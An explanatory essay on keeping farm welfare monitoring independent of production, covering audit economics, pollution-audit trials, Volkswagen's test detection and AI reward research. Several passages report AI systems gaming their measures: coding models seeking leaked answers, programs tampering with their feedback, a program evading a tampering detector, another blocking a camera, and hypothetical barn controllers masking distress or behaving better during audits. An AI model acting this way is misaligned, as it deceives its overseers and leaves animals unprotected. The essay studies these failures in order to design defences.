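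In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied whether leading models would look for answers to unfamiliar programming problems. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching the project's history for a later correction. Gui had made sure the answers were not there, so the study measures attempts to cheat, not successes. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak, and the results from Khalifa and colleagues make that plausible.

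### Models as judges of their own work

A model can also overrate its work without tampering with a test. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, yet the models ranked their own output above better human work.

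This finding concerns judgement rather than gaming, because a model may fail to see what is wrong with its answer. Training can spread such errors. Wang and colleagues explain that when developers use one AI model to grade another, the reward reflects the grader's biases and blind spots, and the graded model can learn to give answers that fit them.

On a farm, self-preference would matter if the same language model recommended changes to the barn and then wrote the welfare report. The report could overrate the results even if every sensor reading in it was correct. A count of distress calls leaves less room for this bias than a written judgement of whether the flock is doing well.

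### How much applies to a farm

In both the coding experiments and the microphone example, the program can influence whatever produces its score, and its training rewards only the score. The coding models were also more likely to cheat when an honest solution was difficult, as it can be in a barn. Sun concluded that the poultry house would need more ventilation capacity to prevent heat stress completely. Once the fans are at full speed, a controller cannot use them to cool the birds further, but it might still be able to change what a sensor detects.

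A barn controller usually has far fewer options than a coding model, but it needs only one suitable action to game a measurement, as in the loud fan example. An engineer can also check every setting of a small controller, which is impossible for a model that writes its own code.

A program on a farm gets few chances to learn. In simulations by Johansen and colleagues, the version they later used in a barn had closed only a little over half the gap to the best possible feed use after 30 flocks. A house raises five to eight flocks a year, so 30 flocks would take about four to six years. Over that time the building deteriorates and the birds and their feed improve, which makes the old data less useful.

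But distress readings arrive much sooner than slaughter weights. A loud fan would lower the count of distress calls within minutes, while poor conditions might take weeks to affect growth. A program that discounted the future as steeply as Zheng's would give almost no weight to that later loss. It could therefore learn to hide distress long before it learned to raise a better flock.

Vendors can also overcome the shortage of data by pooling data from many farms. A company with software in 1,000 broiler houses would collect data on 5,000 to 8,000 flocks a year. If its engineers compared versions of the software and kept the one with the fewest distress alerts, they might select a version that misses more distress, even if none of the programs in the barns could learn.

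People on a farm provide a check that most coding experiments lack. In Denmark the operator noticed the cold stress, which the program's objective did not include. Sun also describes learning programs that steer manure-cleaning robots, one of which often collided with cows, which anyone standing in the barn would notice. Staff are less likely to notice that a microphone is missing calls, particularly if the farm bought it so that they could spend less time with the birds.

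Using human feedback as part of the reward can also cause problems. *Grower-in-the-Loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Climate Control* (2025) tested programs in a simulated greenhouse with imperfect advice from growers. Profit fell by 9.4% when the advice changed the reward, but rose by 6.8% or 8.4% when it influenced the choice of action. A barn manager's occasional mistakes could similarly mislead a program that treated every comment as part of its score.

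Coding models may also have learned to cheat in earlier training, while a simple fan controller can find a trick only by trying it. That difference would shrink if a farm let a general-purpose AI agent run the barn's computer. The agent might have access to the welfare records and alarm thresholds as well as the fans, which would give it many more ways to improve a score without helping the birds.

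## Does independent measurement make reports more truthful?

The case for separating duties is that an AI agent running a barn cannot edit welfare records it has no access to, and a farmer cannot understate a lameness count that somebody else makes. But an outside assessor has interests too, and may want to keep a client or go home early. Economists have worked out when separating duties should help. The best field evidence comes from pollution control, where investigators can establish the true figure more easily than they can for animal welfare.

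### Bonuses for the task that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina had given her students the test answers to improve her own rating.

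In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The worker does some of both without a bonus. If the worker does not mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is:

*bonus = value of a unit of measured work − (units of unmeasured work lost × value of each)*

Suppose an hour staff spend on helping chickens grow is worth £20 to a poultry company, and an hour spent looking after weak birds is worth £16. Each extra hour on growth takes half an hour away from the weak birds, which loses £8 of care, so the best bonus for growth is £12 an hour. If an hour of care were worth more than £40, any bonus for growth would do more harm than good. The bonus should be smaller still if the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

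The formula uses the employer's values, so a company that puts no value on weak birds would pay the full £20, and under the theory that would be efficient for the company. A buyer or a government that cares about the birds would have to change what the company gains from those birds.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how to divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. Their answer is to give one worker the tasks easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other those hardest to measure, with weaker bonuses and a lighter load. The first worker can then work for a bonus without neglecting anything the employer cannot see. It is never best to make both workers responsible for the same task.

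A farm could follow this advice up to a point by paying one person for growth and another a fixed wage to look after sick animals. But Holmstrom and Milgrom assume in their model that the employer can separate the tasks, and they warn that this is often impossible, as when a factory worker trades quality for speed. A fan setting affects both growth and comfort, so the farm cannot assign the two effects to different people. It can still have one party choose the setting and another measure the result, but this does not ensure that the second party will report the result honestly.

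### One neutral investigator or two opponents

In 1999 the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked why a court might prefer two lawyers arguing opposite sides to one neutral investigator. Their answer applies when nobody can see how hard investigators searched, so their rewards depend on the final decision instead.

In an invented example, an authority can raise a limit on stocking density, lower it or leave it unchanged. One search might find evidence that the birds would cope with more crowding, and another might find evidence that they are already suffering. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the limit stays the same. Each search costs £100 and has a 40% chance of success.

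Suppose a single investigator gets a fee only if the limit changes. The chance of a fee is 40% with one search and 48% with two, because a second success would cancel the first. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so the fee has to reach £1,250 for that search to raise the investigator's expected fee by £100. The authority would then pay £600 on average.

Suppose two opponents each get a fee only if the decision goes their way. When both search, each has a 24% chance of winning, so a fee of about £417 is enough to cover the cost. The authority pays about £200 on average and gets the same two searches.

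The advantage disappears if the authority can check the work, since it could then pay one neutral person £100 per search. The authority can often check routine monitoring, because an assessor either scores the whole herd or does not. The argument applies more to disputed decisions, such as how many birds the law should allow. It also applies to a consultant who earns a fee when a farm adopts a change, and so gains little from looking for the harm that change would do.

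Opponents also need comparable reasons to search for evidence. In *Searching for evidence* (2019), Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach model a firm that wants approval for a merger and a regulator that wants to block it. Each can look for evidence on three questions. The firm has far more to gain and investigates all three. The regulator may then give up, leaving the judge with only the firm's evidence, because its own search is unlikely to change the outcome enough to be worth the cost.

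Restricting the case to two questions can lead the regulator to take part again. The judge loses a source of information but may decide better because the remaining evidence is more balanced. A poultry company seeking permission for denser stocking would usually have more money at stake than the officials or charities opposing it, so a long list of technical requirements could favour the company.

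### When the monitor sides with the monitored

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) considers an owner, a supervisor and a worker who makes parts. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. A supervisor who earns only a fixed salary gains nothing from a false report, so the owner can get the truth cheaply.

That changes if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor. The worker gains from a lower count of faulty parts and can share that gain with the supervisor. In the extreme case, where the owner sees only the report and the supervisor can always understate the faults, the report is useless and the owner has no reason to hire a supervisor. The reward doesn't have to be money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers.

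A second sign of the truth can help make reports more truthful. For example, if faulty parts later cause breakdowns, the owner can tie part of the supervisor's pay to those breakdowns. Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier because people have time to return favours, which may explain why some organisations rotate their inspectors. Rotating vets would have a drawback on a dairy farm, since a vet who knows the herd can see how individual cows have changed.

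The monitored party can also pay the monitor not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this kind of collusion to Tirole's model and find that the employer can ignore it when looking is cheap and likely to produce information. A camera that records every milking comes closer to that condition than a vet who has to drive to the farm, though somebody still has to review the footage.

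### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Few governments have tested these ideas properly. The Indian state of Gujarat did so with environmental audits, in an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit by a certified private firm. An auditor visited in each of three seasons, took readings of the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report.

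But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. So many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half stayed under the old system. The other half came under new rules:

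- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

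Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some factories under the old system, without telling those auditors in advance. That allowed a direct comparison:

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with back-checks | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
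| Back-check dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had apparently written down figures that would pass without attracting attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the surplus of dust readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) shows that auditors still made up some readings.

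Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied. Any tendency for better auditors to volunteer for the better-paid work therefore does not explain the result.

### Did the factories get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

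The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which polluted less but still exceeded the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded it more than tenfold. Accurate reports changed behaviour where a bad report was likely to lead to these measures.

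The average fall is partly due to a few factories under the old system with very high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because the same factories had a record of violations.

They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but stress that both figures depend on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effects might fade over time if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

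### What the trial cannot separate

The experiment compared the whole package with the old system, so the results do not show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks each contributed. There were too few factories to test each one separately.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling gradually, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while the other group showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but something else might have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks help. Under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately soon after an unexpected check at one of their factories.

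Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditor but the factory still chooses who it is, the factory can pick a lenient one. Without checks, a better-paid auditor can still invent readings. Back-checks alone do little if lenient auditors still win the next contract. The reasoning is sound and fits Tirole's account of hidden favours, but the trial did not test it.

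Farm assurance resembles Gujarat's old system wherever the farm picks and pays its own certifier. A farm scheme could copy every part of the reform. The main difficulty is that back-checks work best when two honest people get nearly the same answer. The Gujarat auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, but in the 2023 CattleEye test, one vet confirmed only about half of the cows the other had called lame.

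Suppose two such vets each typically find 24 lame cows in a herd of 200 but agree on only 12 of them. Even if neither is stricter overall, their totals for one herd could easily differ by up to ten cows, so an auditor who reports 16 where the checker finds 24 may be honest. Over ten herds, the average difference should stay within about three cows, so an auditor who was eight short every time would stand out. Back-checks could therefore expose a persistently lenient assessor, but they could not show that any one report was false.

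Back-checks would also miss proxy gaming such as the cosmetic action (*z*) in the invented broiler farm, because the action would raise both readings. Independent assessors are also not necessarily skilled, as the official foot scoring at Danish slaughterhouses showed.

### Air monitors in China

Gujarat kept human auditors and changed their incentives. China instead automated its air-pollution readings, partly because the central government suspected that local officials were tampering with them.

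Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after the day each place switched. The method relies on there being no reason for the air itself to get dirtier that day. They made 654 such comparisons for PM10, particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across. Reported pollution rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher, so the old figures had been about a quarter lower than the new ones.

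According to Greenstone and colleagues, people also responded to the news by searching online more for face masks and air filters after automation. The earlier figures had probably led some residents to take too few precautions.

A jump on the day of the switch could also occur if the new instruments read higher than the old ones. But Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities where the air had actually been dirtier, where officials had the most to hide or lose. This pattern makes it less likely that the change of instruments explains the whole increase, though it doesn't prove tampering in any one city.

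People can still falsify readings from automatic monitors. In 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted officials who had stuffed cotton yarn into air-quality monitors to filter the air. The sensors and data links worked as designed, but the readings were wrong. A farm worker could similarly lower an ammonia reading by hanging a wet cloth over the sensor.

The Chinese result applies most directly to the readings a farm already takes with simple instruments, such as temperature, humidity and ammonia. If those readings went straight to an outside body, a farm could no longer delete a bad night's readings. Sending lameness scores the same way would also stop a farm from editing them, but would not make them more accurate.

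### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

An independent laboratory can measure a machine accurately and still get a false picture if the machine behaves differently during the test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that made them run differently when they were being tested. The engine controller detected whether the car was on a test stand from its speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a stand even though the car's wheels are moving.

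Software in Volkswagen cars ran the emission controls fully when its inputs matched an official test, and cut them back on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in a September 2015 notice that this raised emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

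This was proxy gaming rather than tampering, because the cars' emissions really were low during the test and nobody interfered with the laboratory's instruments. A second laboratory running the same test would have confirmed the first result.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring emissions with portable equipment as they drove the cars. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that expected American diesels to be clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. A BMW on the same routes mostly stayed near or below the limit, so the equipment and the roads did not cause the high readings.

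Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars in December 2014 to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

The road test worked because it was a held-out indicator, a measure that nobody had used to judge the cars and that the engineers had not designed the software to pass. It also measured the pollutant the law was meant to limit, so the company could not dismiss it as irrelevant.

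A barn controller could detect a welfare audit from the date in the farm's calendar, or from lights coming on and a door opening at an unusual hour. If a learning program's reward depended only on results from audit days, it could learn by trial and error, without an engineer writing a rule, that extra ventilation raised its reward on those days and wasted electricity on others. Farmers who know the audit date can already increase ventilation by hand that day.

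Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they were being tested, and a farm system could similarly improve conditions during an inspection. This could distort air readings and observations of behaviour more than lesion scores. Extra ventilation clears ammonia from a house within hours, but sore feet and healed fractures reflect conditions over weeks, so an assessor who examines the birds' feet learns something about the days when nobody was visiting.

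### Cameras in slaughterhouses

Slaughterhouses are the main place where the law already requires cameras to protect animals. Since 2018, slaughterhouses in England have had to film every area that holds live animals, keep the recordings for 90 days and show them to official vets on request. These vets work on behalf of the Food Standards Agency, not the slaughterhouse, but the slaughterhouse installs and maintains the cameras and stores the footage.

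This only partly separates the duties. A business that deleted an hour of embarrassing footage would have to explain the gap, which discourages deletion. But the business also chooses, within the rules, where each camera points, and a worker's back or a metal gate can hide an animal.

The larger difficulty is time, because a plant with ten cameras running for eight hours produces 80 hours of video a day. A vet who watched half an hour of it would see about 0.6%. That is enough to notice rough handling that happens every few minutes, but the vet would almost always miss a single bad incident unless somebody reported it or the vet happened to be there.

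In July 2021 the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast secret footage from an English abattoir that killed horses. The campaign group Animal Aid had filmed it in late 2019 and early 2020, when cameras had been compulsory for more than a year. The footage appeared to show workers shooting horses from a distance and killing some in front of others. The broadcast does not establish whether the abattoir's own cameras missed these events or whether nobody acted on the recordings. Either way, the public learned of them through a camera that the abattoir did not control.

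Some companies have brought in outside reviewers. Around 2010, the American meat company Cargill hired Arrowsight, a firm that watches video remotely, to check how staff handled cattle at its beef plants. Cargill pays for this, as the Gujarat factories paid their auditors, but for a different purpose. Managers who want to know whether workers overuse electric prods have a reason to want accurate reports, but less reason to want anyone outside the company to read them.

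Software can reduce how much video people have to watch. The Dutch meat company Vion has used a system, developed with the consultancy Deloitte and the welfare group Eyes on Animals, that picks out clips of possible mishandling for a person to judge. Reviewers who see only the selected clips cannot find incidents the software missed, so they would need to watch some unselected footage as well.

No known controlled trial has tested whether outside or automated review of slaughterhouse video reduces suffering, so the case for it rests mainly on companies' own accounts and on the results from pollution audits. A trial would be easier to run than the one in Gujarat, where a back-checker arrived about ten days after the first measurement and measured different smoke. With video, a second reviewer can watch the same footage as the first, so changed conditions can't explain a disagreement.

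A slaughterhouse is also easier to monitor than a farm. Many animals pass a few fixed points, staff cause most of the harm that cameras can show, and an official vet is already in the building. On a farm, the worst problems may develop over weeks in a dim shed, with no act of cruelty for a reviewer to spot. Filming the shed would preserve evidence for others to examine, but they would still have to assess the animals' condition.

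## How could production and welfare monitoring be separated on a farm?

Production and welfare are hard to separate when one fan setting affects both. But a farm can give the measuring, the records or the choice of assessor to someone who gains nothing from a good result. Some designs in the table do this, and others reduce what a farm or program can gain from a misleading score.

| Design | What it mainly prevents | What it leaves open |
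|---|---|---|
| Measuring at the slaughterhouse | Choosing a good day or hiding animals | Animals that never arrive |
| Outside custody of raw data | Editing, deleting or withholding records | Interference with the sensor |
| A monitor paid from a common fund | Leniency to keep a client | Careless scoring |
| Random back-checks | Large false reports | Small ones, and gaming that improves both readings |
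| Held-out or rotating indicators | Gaming of the rewarded measure | Weak reasons to improve the others |
| Welfare floors | Trading basic welfare for output | Improvement above the minimum |
| Decoupled approval | A program profiting from corrupted feedback | Mistaken approval |

### Measuring at the slaughterhouse

Slaughterhouses already score broilers' feet, and assessors can examine pigs there too. They see animals from many farms under the same lighting, without carrying disease into the sheds. *The importance of slaughterhouses in monitoring the occurrence of tail biting* reports that mild bite marks are easier to see on a carcass than on a live pig. A farmer cannot prepare for this inspection at the last minute, because the wounds may be weeks old.

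Scuri, Recchia and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Abattoir-Based Measures and On-Farm Pig Welfare Indicators*, tested how well wounds at slaughter match conditions on the farm. They examined 18,333 carcasses from 86 Italian farms, with six or seven seconds per carcass, and compared the results with vets' assessments in the national monitoring system. Pigs from better-managed farms had fewer skin and ear wounds, but tail wounds had no clear relation to anything the vets had recorded, including tail biting. The vets could have visited up to a year earlier, so the two sets of scores often described different pigs.

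Cameras could do the scoring faster. *Non-Invasive Human-Free Diagnosis Methods for Assessing Pig Welfare at Abattoirs* describes one that found 77.8% of tail wounds and wrongly flagged 0.3% of sound tails. If 34 of 1,000 pigs had tail wounds, it would find about 26 of them and wrongly flag about three of the other pigs. Humidity and poor light can spoil the pictures, and cleaning can tilt the camera. CORDIS's *Animal Welfare Indicators at the SlaughterHouse* reports that the European Union project aWISH had 22 installations of such technology by October 2025, and that validation studies were under way.

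Pigs that die on the farm never reach the slaughterhouse camera, and some of the wounds it records happened in the lorry or the waiting pens. The results also arrive too late to help the animals measured. A slaughterhouse is not always neutral, either. Vion Food Group's *Final year of aWISH-EU project underway* (2025) describes sensors in the company's own plant at Groenlo. Vion has less reason than a farmer to hide wounds that happened on the farm, but it sells the meat and has a reputation to protect. If an integrator owns both the birds and the slaughterhouse, moving the measurement there does little to separate welfare monitoring from production.

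### Keeping the raw data off the farm

Buller and colleagues point out that most sensor data stays on the farm that produced it and is rarely shared along the supply chain. Under outside custody, recordings would go straight to a body that neither the farm nor the vendor controls, so the farm could see its results but not delete or withhold them.

No livestock trial has tested this separation, and the closest evidence comes from fishing. New Zealand's government is paying for cameras on up to 300 boats, which take about 85% of the inshore catch, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *On-board cameras for commercial fishing vessels*. Crews must report any seabirds and dolphins they catch by accident. Fisheries New Zealand found that, in one longline fishery, crews on boats in a pilot programme reported seabird captures 1.6 times as often when their boats carried cameras. Across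 the whole fleet, crews reported them 2.2 times as often.

Reports of dolphin captures rose too, sevenfold according to RNZ (2024) and sixfold according to the Otago Daily Times' later *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*. RNZ also gives a 46% rise in the reported volume of discarded fish. These are comparisons over time, so some of the increase could reflect more captures, but the industry's own explanation was that crews may be reporting more carefully. The cameras changed what crews reported, although nobody watched most of the video. According to Seafood New Zealand's *The value add of cameras*, the regulator reviewed about 27% of the footage from 37,000 fishing events in the year to June 2025.

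A farm would produce far more video than a boat, since its animals are there all day. The custodian could keep everything for a few months and review random hours. It would be cheaper to leave the video on the farm and have the farm's computer send the custodian a short code each night, calculated from that day's files. Any later change to the files would change the code, so an auditor who asked for a particular day's video could tell whether anyone had altered it.

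Neither version protects the sensor from tampering. The officials in Xi'an who stuffed yarn into air monitors would have sent false readings even to an honest custodian. Somebody also has to act on the recordings. AMPC's *Multispecies animal welfare monitoring* (2026), on a trial of AI cameras at an Australian abattoir, concludes that lasting improvement also needs training, governance and data management.

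### Paying the monitor from a common fund

A farm scheme could copy the Gujarat reform by charging each farm a levy based on its number of animals and putting the money in a common fund. The fund would assign scorers at random and pay them a flat fee, so a scorer who found many lame cows would not lose a customer.

In the dairy scheme that Schillings and colleagues studied, one attraction of the camera was that farmers could stop paying for independent scorers. But if farmers bought the camera, they would still be the customers. A fund could instead pay the camera company, and part of the fee could depend on how closely the camera's scores match the findings of vets who examine the cows' feet.

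A retailer could also pay the scorers, but one such as Marks and Spencer advertises the welfare of its cows, so it gains from good scores too. The fund would have to check the scorers' work, because a scorer on a flat fee earns the same for scoring all fifty cows as for glancing at ten and making up scores for the other forty.

### What a random back-check can catch

Suppose a dairy farm reports that 10% of its cows are lame, when the true figure is 25%. A scorer arrives unannounced, picks 50 cows at random and flags the farm if 10 or more are lame. The scorer would find about 5 lame cows on average if the report were accurate, but 12 or 13 at the true rate.

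*chance of a flag = 1 − chance of finding 9 or fewer lame cows among 50*

The check would flag the false report about 84% of the time. It would also flag an honest farm, where 10% of cows really are lame, about 2.5% of the time because of chance in the sampling.

If the scheme visits one farm in ten each year, the yearly chance of catching the false report is a tenth of 84%, or about 8.4%. A farm that cares only about money will lie unless the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

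*penalty > gain ÷ 0.084, or about 12 times the gain*

A false figure worth £5,000 a year would therefore call for a penalty of about £60,000. The calculation is much less favourable for smaller lies:

| True lameness, when the farm reports 10% | Chance of a flag at a visit | Yearly chance of a flag | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21% | 2.1% | 48 |
| 20% | 56% | 5.6% | 18 |
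| 25% | 84% | 8.4% | 12 |
| 30% | 96% | 9.6% | 10 |

A scheme with the budget to score twice as many cows should visit more farms instead of scoring more cows on each. With 100 cows and a threshold of 17, a visit would catch the 25% farm 98% of the time, but the farm's yearly chance of being caught would rise only from 8.4% to 9.8%. Visiting one farm in five and scoring 50 cows on each would raise that chance to about 17% and halve the necessary penalty, with travel making up most of the extra cost.

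The scheme would also flag some honest farms. If 100 of 1,000 farms reported 10% when the true figure was 25%, and the rest honestly reported 10%, it would flag about eight dishonest farms and two honest ones in a year. A £60,000 penalty would be hard to defend when one in five flagged farms is innocent. If farms had to fail a second visit before being penalised, an honest farm would almost never fail both, while a dishonest farm would do so about 70% of the time. The penalty would then have to be about 14 times the gain.

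This assumes that the scorer recognises lame cows. A scorer who missed half of them would flag the 25% farm only about 9% of the time. A farmer in the study by Schillings and colleagues said that cows sometimes walk faster around people and cover up a slight limp, which can make lameness harder to spot. The scheme would need to compare its scorers with one another and set the threshold to match what they actually find.

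### Indicators that earn nothing

A back-check would miss a trick such as the rubber matting in the passage where cows walk. A held-out indicator, which the scheme collects but never rewards, can reveal this kind of trick because nobody has had a reason to improve that indicator.

If a buyer pays farms for pigs with unwounded tails, ear wounds could serve as a separate check on welfare. Scuri and colleagues found tail wounds on 39% of pigs with intact tails and on 3% of pigs with docked or otherwise shortened tails, so the payment would reward farms for docking. But ear wounds were about twice as common among the pigs without intact tails (8% compared with 4%). They conclude that docking does not fully prevent aggression, since pigs may bite other parts of the body.

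When a held-out measure becomes part of the reward, a learning program may tamper with it instead of doing its task. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained programs to collect apples in a simulated building. The simulation stored each program's feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the program could push the blocks. Programs trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected few apples.

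The researchers then trained a detector to recognise tampering. It caught every episode of tampering by a program that had never trained against it. Next they trained a new program with a penalty in its reward whenever the detector detected possible tampering. This program learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector strongly enough to end the episode. Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector to decide whether to release a system. A farm vendor could likewise use a welfare measure to decide whether to release each version of its software, without ever training the software on that measure.

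Farmers will eventually learn which indicators a scheme collects, and they have little reason to improve one that never affects their income. As a compromise, a scheme could publish a list of six indicators and draw two at random for each visit, so that each has a one in three chance of counting. The payment for each indicator drawn would have to triple to keep the incentive as strong as if all six counted. Rotation works better for foot lesions, healed fractures and body condition than for drinker cleanliness, because a farmer can scrub the drinkers if the draw takes place before the assessor arrives. Assessors would also need training in all six indicators.

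### Floors instead of weights

A welfare floor is a minimum standard that the system must meet regardless of gains elsewhere. Suppose a broiler house's ventilation program counts each part per million (ppm) of ammonia above 20 as a cost of 50p. Lowering ammonia from 30 ppm to 20 ppm then counts as a saving of £5. On a mild night, letting in enough fresh air to do this would add £4 to the heating cost, so the program ventilates. On a freezing night it would add £8, so the program leaves the ammonia at 30 ppm. With a floor, the program can only choose settings that keep ammonia at or below 20 ppm, so it ventilates on the freezing night too, despite the £8 cost.

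With the floor, nobody has to set an exchange rate between heating bills and sore eyes, which they could later quietly lower. But the program has no reason to reduce the level from 20 to 10, even on a night when that would cost pennies. A buyer could add a bonus for levels below the limit, as long as bonuses could not offset levels above it.

Welfare floors can also conflict. Young chicks need warmth and clean air, and a weak heater may not provide both on the coldest nights. The program needs an order of priority for those nights and an alarm that brings a person to the house, but the lasting fix is a larger heater. A floor that depends on a sensor is only as reliable as the sensor, and a program or worker that can lower the reading can meet the limit without meeting the birds' needs. Floors on space or perches avoid this problem because an inspector can check them with a tape measure.

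### Feedback that a controller cannot turn to its advantage

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval on the same apple-collecting task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is rated on the action it has just taken, so it learns to repeat an action that corrupts the rating. Under decoupled approval, the program randomly chooses two actions, each independently, from the same set of preferences. It carries out one and learns only from a rating it requests for the other.

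The loud fan beside the microphone shows why this can work. Suppose rating software built by vets gives the comfortable setting 7 points and the loud fan 5. The software also takes account of how calm the house sounds, so every rating rises by 4 while the loud fan is drowning out the birds:

| Setting in use | Rating of the comfortable setting | Rating of the loud fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 7 | 5 |
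| Loud fan | 11 | 9 |

An ordinary program receives a rating only for the setting in use. It compares 7 for the comfortable setting with 9 for the loud fan and learns to run the fan. A decoupled program that tries each setting half the time gets an average rating of 9 for the comfortable setting and 7 for the loud fan. The comfortable setting keeps its true lead of 2 because the false 4 points are added equally often to both ratings. Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, such a program learns as it would from uncorrupted feedback if the corruption adds the same amount to every rating.

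They tested the idea with two common learning methods, Q-learning and policy gradients:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
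| Feedback the program could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that programs disturb the blocks at a rate of about 6% even when they gain nothing from it. Much of the improvement came before the decoupling. The approval programs considered only the rating of the next action, so they had no reason to look for the blocks, though they did tamper with them when they came across them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

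The guarantee fails if an action improves only its own rating. If running the loud fan raised its own score from 5 to 9 and left the other action's score at 7, the two averages would be equal at 7, and any larger boost would favour the fan. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. Their programs trained for about 100 million steps. A barn controller that acts every five minutes would take around 950 years to do that many, so most of the training would have to happen in simulation.

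Someone must also be able to rate fan settings that are not in use. A count of distress calls is not enough, because it reflects only the current setting. A vet or an experienced stockman might be able to do it, but their time is expensive. That cost could fall, since Uesato and colleagues mention other approval methods that learned to play simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

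Later work studied tricks that take several steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained programs to optimise only their next step, while an overseer rated how useful that step would be in the long run. In one test, a program was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. With the *MONA* method, it did not learn this, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward or approval.

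The overseer's rating must not depend on what happens afterwards. In a test with loan applications, cheating returned when the researchers let a second, fixed model finish the task and used its result as the rating. A vet would therefore have to judge a planned barn setting without waiting to see whether the distress count fell. If the vet is wrong about what helps the birds, the program will learn the mistake. The farm could still record the distress count as a held-out check.

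Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not prevent tricks that take a single step, and switching on a loud fan is one of those. The method would help more against a controller that learned to draw birds out of the camera's view an hour before each recording. They also expect the program to perform somewhat worse, because it will not find good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate, and they consider the method probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

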